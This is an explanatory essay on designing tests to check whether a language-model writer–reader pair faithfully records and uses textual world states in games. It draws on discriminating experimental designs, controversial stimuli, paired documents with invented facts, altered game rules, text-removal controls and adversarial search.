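| **New to the pair** | A chess set with five pieces in a drawer. A right prediction may come from knowledge of chess. A wrong one is a clear sign of a fault, because even that knowledge didn't prevent it. | An invented castle with five items hidden in each room. A right prediction means the information came through the text. A wrong one means a fault in the text or the reader, or an input that is too hard. |

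Successes in the bottom right cell are the most useful, but even there a correct prediction doesn't prove that the text is true, because a complete code keeps working however the inputs change. The tester still has to compare some of the texts with the facts.

### Three explanations for one prediction

Suppose that a pair correctly predicts seven items in a training room. It may be a sound pair, whose writer counts every item and whose reader takes the number literally. It may be the original counting pair, whose reader adds two to the visible items. Or the reader may ignore the number in the text because it knows that rooms of this kind hold seven items. These explanations predict:

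| Room | Sound pair | Reader adds two | Reader answers from knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 items, 2 hidden | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 items, none hidden | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 12 items, none hidden | 12 | 14 | 7 |

The second room exposes the learned correction, but both the sound pair and a reader that answers from knowledge pass there. Only the third room distinguishes the sound pair, the learned correction and the reader that answers from knowledge.

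In general, for a room with $n$ items of which $k$ are hidden, the three explanations predict $n$, $n-k+2$ and 7. These predictions all differ unless $k=2$, $n=7$ or $n-k=5$. An input can therefore be far from the training distribution and still be a poor test. For example, a room with twelve items, seven of them hidden, is very unlike the training rooms, but the second and third explanations both predict 7.

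The size of the gaps between predictions also matters, because a reader may sometimes be off by one or two for no interesting reason. The closest two predictions are only two apart with twelve items and none hidden, but six apart with twenty items and eight hidden, where the predictions are 20, 14 and 7.

No choice of room can separate the original pair from the earlier one whose writer adds two, because both always predict $n-k+2$.

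### Designing experiments to tell models apart

Statisticians have studied this problem since at least the 1960s. As Wiens (2009) recounts in *Robust discrimination designs*, Hunter and Reiner proposed a simple procedure in 1965 for deciding between two models. Fit both to the measurements so far, find the condition where their predictions differ most, take the next measurement there, and repeat. If $\eta_0$ and $\eta_1$ are the models' predictions and $\hat\theta_0$ and $\hat\theta_1$ their fitted parameters, the next condition is

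$$x_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_x \big\{\eta_1(x \mid \hat\theta_1) - \eta_0(x \mid \hat\theta_0)\big\}^2$$

Wiens gives an example with two curves that rise and then level off:

$$\eta_1(x) = 1 - e^{-x}, \qquad \eta_0(x) = \frac{1.22\,x}{0.91 + x}$$

For $x$ between 0.1 and 5, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.043. At $x = 1.1$ both are about 0.667, so a measurement there would not help tell them apart. The gap is largest at $x = 0.3$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty measurements at that point have a 73% chance of detecting that the first curve is the right one, with a 10% chance of a false alarm.

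When the noise is normally distributed, the expected evidence from a measurement is proportional to the square of the gap. If the same were true of a reader's miscounts, one room with a gap of six would provide as much expected evidence as nine rooms with a gap of two.

A rival model with adjustable parameters is harder to rule out, because it can often imitate the right one. In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov dealt with this by assuming that one model is right and looking for the set of measurements that the rival fits worst, even with its best parameters:

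$$\max_\xi \; \min_{\theta_0} \int \big\{\eta_1(x) - \eta_0(x \mid \theta_0)\big\}^2 \, \xi(dx)$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of measurements taken at each $x$.

In the counting game, the tester wouldn't know in advance that the reader adds exactly two, so suppose the rival explanation is that the writer counts only visible items and the reader adds some fixed number $c$. If a room has $k$ hidden items, the rival's prediction differs from the sound pair's by $k - c$. If every test room has nothing hidden, a rival with $c = 0$ is right every time, although its writer can't count hidden items. When $k$ varies, the best-fitting $c$ is the average of $k$, and the average squared gap between the predictions is then the variance of $k$. This gap is largest when half the rooms have as few hidden items as possible and half have as many as possible.

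The same reasoning applies to a reader that always predicts some fixed number $m$, except that the total number of items has to vary. If the game allows 10 to 20 items per room and up to eight hidden, the best design against either rival uses equal numbers of four kinds of room: 10 items with none hidden, 10 with eight hidden, 20 with none hidden, and 20 with eight hidden.

These methods assume that one of the listed models is correct, and Wiens warns against relying on that. The real reader might add two for each drawer, or have memorised a list. Wiens instead allows each model to be slightly wrong and chooses the design that does best in the worst case. In the example with the two curves, this replaces repeated measurements at 0.3 with measurements spread from 0.2 to 0.7, plus a few near 5. A tester could similarly include some rooms with 14 or 17 items and three or five hidden, though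 this would slightly reduce power against the listed rivals. *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models* (Braess and Dette, 2011) covers cases with more than two models to separate.

### Controversial stimuli

Nobody has a formula for what a trained neural network will predict, but it is easy to run two networks and see where they disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used this to find out which image-recognition networks judge images most like people do. Ordinary images are little help, because accurate networks mostly agree on them. Golan and colleagues instead generated images that two networks classify differently. To find an image that network A takes for a 7 and network B for a 3, they maximised

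$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that A gives to there being a 7 in the image. The score is high only if each network is confident of its own digit and confident that the other digit is absent. The search starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to raise the score.

In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and the researchers compared the ratings with the outputs of nine networks. Networks trained only to label images often confidently detected digits in images that looked like noise to people. A model that had learned what images of each digit look like matched human judgement best. The label-trained networks matched it better on the ordinary digits alone, so a test with only familiar inputs would have favoured the wrong models. No model predicted a person's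 ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

This method's main attraction is that when two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, whatever the truth is. The tester needs to establish the truth only for the inputs that the search selects, which helps when each check takes a doctor an hour. The weakness is that the search misses faults the models share, because their outputs then agree.

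For a text game, a tester could train several writer–reader pairs, generate thousands of rooms, and keep the rooms where the pairs' predictions differ most. If every pair had learned the same error, such as adding two, their predictions would agree and the tester would miss it. The tester would do better to include some pairs trained on other games, or to give the same texts to an independent reader and look for disagreements with the trained one.

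### Invented facts and paired documents

These methods choose among possible inputs, but someone still has to construct inputs that general knowledge can't answer. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encode Once, Answer Many* to test a system that converts a document into changes to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions without seeing the document. They also tested the unmodified model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the document in its prompt, which is closer to a reader with a textual state:

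| Test | No document | Document in the prompt | Document converted to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, organisations and places: right | 1.3% | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| One fact replaced with an invented value: right | 0.4% | 93.8% | 72.5% |
| Same, for two copies with different values: both right | 0% | 88.6% | 56.3% |
| Well-known fact contradicted: answer follows the document | 0% | 84.7% | 56.1% |
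| Well-known fact contradicted: answer from memory | 100% | 11.9% | 32.4% |

The reader almost never guesses invented facts, so a right answer has to come from the document. For the same reason, a test that uses only invented facts can't measure how often the reader overrides the document with its own answer, which happened 11.9% of the time in the last test.

Invented names also leave the reader able to use most of its general knowledge. If the state says a "zorbin" spent an hour in the freezer, the reader can predict that it will be cold without any information about zorbins. Invented names are therefore a weaker safeguard here than in the earlier experiment with invented people, where the questions were about arbitrary preferences that nothing else in the prompt could reveal.

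The last column suggests another risk, that a reader may answer from memory more often when the state is vague or incomplete. The model did so almost three times as often when it had only an imperfect version of the document, and a textual state is also an imperfect version of something longer. This is only a hint, though, because Zhong and colleagues' imperfect version was a set of weights rather than a text.

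The advantage of paired documents is that the tester doesn't need to know what general knowledge the reader has. For example, two games might be identical except that the key is in the third drawer in one and the eighth in the other. The tester asks the reader to predict the same thing in both. A reader that relies on general knowledge will give the same answer each time, so it can be right in at most one game.

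The tester should move the key in the game and let the writer produce a new text. If the two texts are the same, the writer has left out the location of the key. Editing the finished text tests only the reader. *MEMWM* (2026), which presents a text world model that retrieves stored notes, has a good set of such edits. The original state describes a kitchen with a clean mug on the countertop and an apple in a closed fridge. One edit swaps the mug and the apple, another makes the mug dirty, and another opens the fridge. A fourth version only rewords the description. *MEMWM* uses the set to show that scores based on word overlap can stay high after a fact has changed, but the set would work just as well for testing a reader. If the next action is to open the fridge, the reader's prediction should change after the swap but not after the rewording.

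Editing a passage often produces an invalid test input, because the edit may leave a clue to the original fact in another sentence or contradict that sentence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, had a language model remove or blur the fact that answers a question while leaving the rest of the passage largely unchanged. Two postgraduate students then checked two sets of 1,000 examples and rejected more than a fifth of each, keeping 762 and 791. A game engine largely avoids such errors because it can rerun the whole game from an altered starting point, so every later observation is consistent with the change.

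### Changing the game itself

A text game also lets the tester change how the world works. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made a mild change of this kind to ALFWorld. Normally an object is equally likely to start in any of the places the game allows. They made the probability of the $r$-th most likely place proportional to $r^{-1.25}$. With ten places, the most likely one would hold the object 42% of the time instead of 10%. The tasks and the allowed places stayed the same, but language-model agents did worse. The agents mostly recovered when they could ask for a list of the remaining places with the correct probabilities.

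General knowledge can strongly mislead an agent, as one of the standard games shows. The task was to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, but the egg was already there. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove burners until it ran out of moves. When it had a list of possible places, it tried the sensible ones first, asked again, and eventually found the egg.

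A program produced these lists from starting probabilities and update rules that Kumar and colleagues specified by hand, so this isn't a test of a trained writer. The agent also had to act instead of predicting observations. But an egg in a garbage can is an excellent fact for a test, because a reader that correctly predicts that the player will find it there has almost certainly got it from the text.

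Altered rules go further than invented names, which still let the reader rely on how objects usually behave. The reader can't do that in a game where fridges heat food or a key works only when turned anticlockwise. But a reader may apply a strange rule badly even when the text is perfect, so the tester should first check that the reader understands the rule.

If the tester changes a rule, the player has to read about it or see it in action before the prediction that counts. Otherwise, nothing in the history would show that this fridge heats food, so a perfect writer couldn't record it, a perfect reader would still predict cold milk, and the failure would be the tester's fault. Once the player has encountered the rule, the prediction fairly tests whether the writer keeps it in the textual state and the reader uses it.

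### Removing or exchanging the text

Even with a carefully constructed input, the reader may be able to answer without the text. The simplest check is to ask for the prediction with the text removed. On ROPES, a standard set of reading questions that Zhong and colleagues used, the model scored 57.1 with the passage and 35.6 without it, so it could get more than half of its score without the passage.

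Zhang and colleagues removed only the key fact, and told 39 models to answer from the passage alone or reply "I don't know". Every model sometimes gave the right answer anyway, and in most families the larger models did so more often. Reasoning before answering could make a model less likely to decline. Qwen3.6-27B answered 57% of the questions it should have declined when it reasoned first, and 28% when it didn't, counting both right and wrong answers. A reader in a world model has to predict something, so it would probably guess even more.

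In *MEMWM*, removing the retrieved notes from the prompt made the predicted states less accurate in all three environments. This is reasonable evidence that the model was using the notes. However, removing them is itself a distribution shift, so a model trained with notes in its prompt may also do worse simply because the new prompt differs from those in training.

The tester can avoid this by giving the reader a state from another game and asking the original question, which keeps the prompt in its usual form. In Zhong and colleagues' version, the model was right 17.1% of the time with an unrelated passage and 18.4% with none, so the two controls gave similar results. But 6.3% of its answers with the unrelated passage contained material from that passage. A textual state from a similar game might interfere more, since its contents would look relevant.

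If the exchanged text never gives the right answer by chance, the drop in accuracy from the right text to the exchanged one estimates how often the reader follows the text. This frequency is $1-L$ in the earlier mixture calculation.

Exchanging or removing the whole text would give a misleading result for the chess set. Without the text, the reader would have no information that there was a chess set in the room, and its accuracy would collapse. This would show that the reader relies on the text, but not that it uses only the words "a complete chess set" and ignores the number 27. Deleting just the number would reveal this, because the reader would still predict 32. A control therefore has to exchange or remove only the fact whose truth is in question.

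### Adversarial search

A tester can also search for inputs on which the pair fails. One way is to start from an ordinary room, make small random changes, keep those that increase the prediction error, and repeat. This can find rare failures much faster than random testing, which needs about 30,000 rooms for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if one room in 10,000 causes one. In the counting game, a third hidden item makes the prediction wrong by one and a fourth makes it wrong by two, so a search would quickly move towards rooms full of closed drawers. But if the fault affects only one rare word, the error doesn't increase gradually as the room changes, and the search may do no better than random testing.

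An input that makes a model fail in this way is an adversarial example, which Golan and colleagues treat as a disagreement between the model and the correct answer. They point out that searching for such an input may change the correct answer too. If the search alters a picture of a 3 until people also see a 7, a network that answers 7 is correct. People who search for adversarial images usually allow only tiny changes and assume that these don't change the correct answer. A text game doesn't need that restriction, because its engine can compute the correct answer after every change.

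The bigger difficulty is that a thorough search can make almost any reader fail. Golan and colleagues tested a network that had trained on a wide variety of images without digits, and their search still produced meaningless images in which the network detected digits. A language model would probably struggle with a castle of sixty doors whose names differ by one letter, even with a flawless description, and its failure would show only that the task is hard.

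A failure should count only if the input is valid and the reader succeeds on the same input when given a true text in ordinary wording. An input is valid if the game's rules allow it and the history determines the answer. When both conditions hold, the writer's text is the likely cause of the failure.

The second check needs care when the errors cancel, because a reader that adds two will also fail on the true text. Before discarding such a case, the tester should give the true text to an independent reader. If that reader succeeds, the failure is evidence of an error in the trained reader. If it also fails, the input is probably too hard.

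A search that finds no failure is weak evidence that a pair is sound. Golan and colleagues' search sometimes found no image with a high enough score for a given combination of networks and digits. That can happen because the networks agree about those digits, or because the search got stuck. Random testing, unlike an unsuccessful search, puts a limit on how often the pair is likely to fail. If a pair predicts correctly in 300 randomly chosen rooms, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1% of rooms drawn in the same way.
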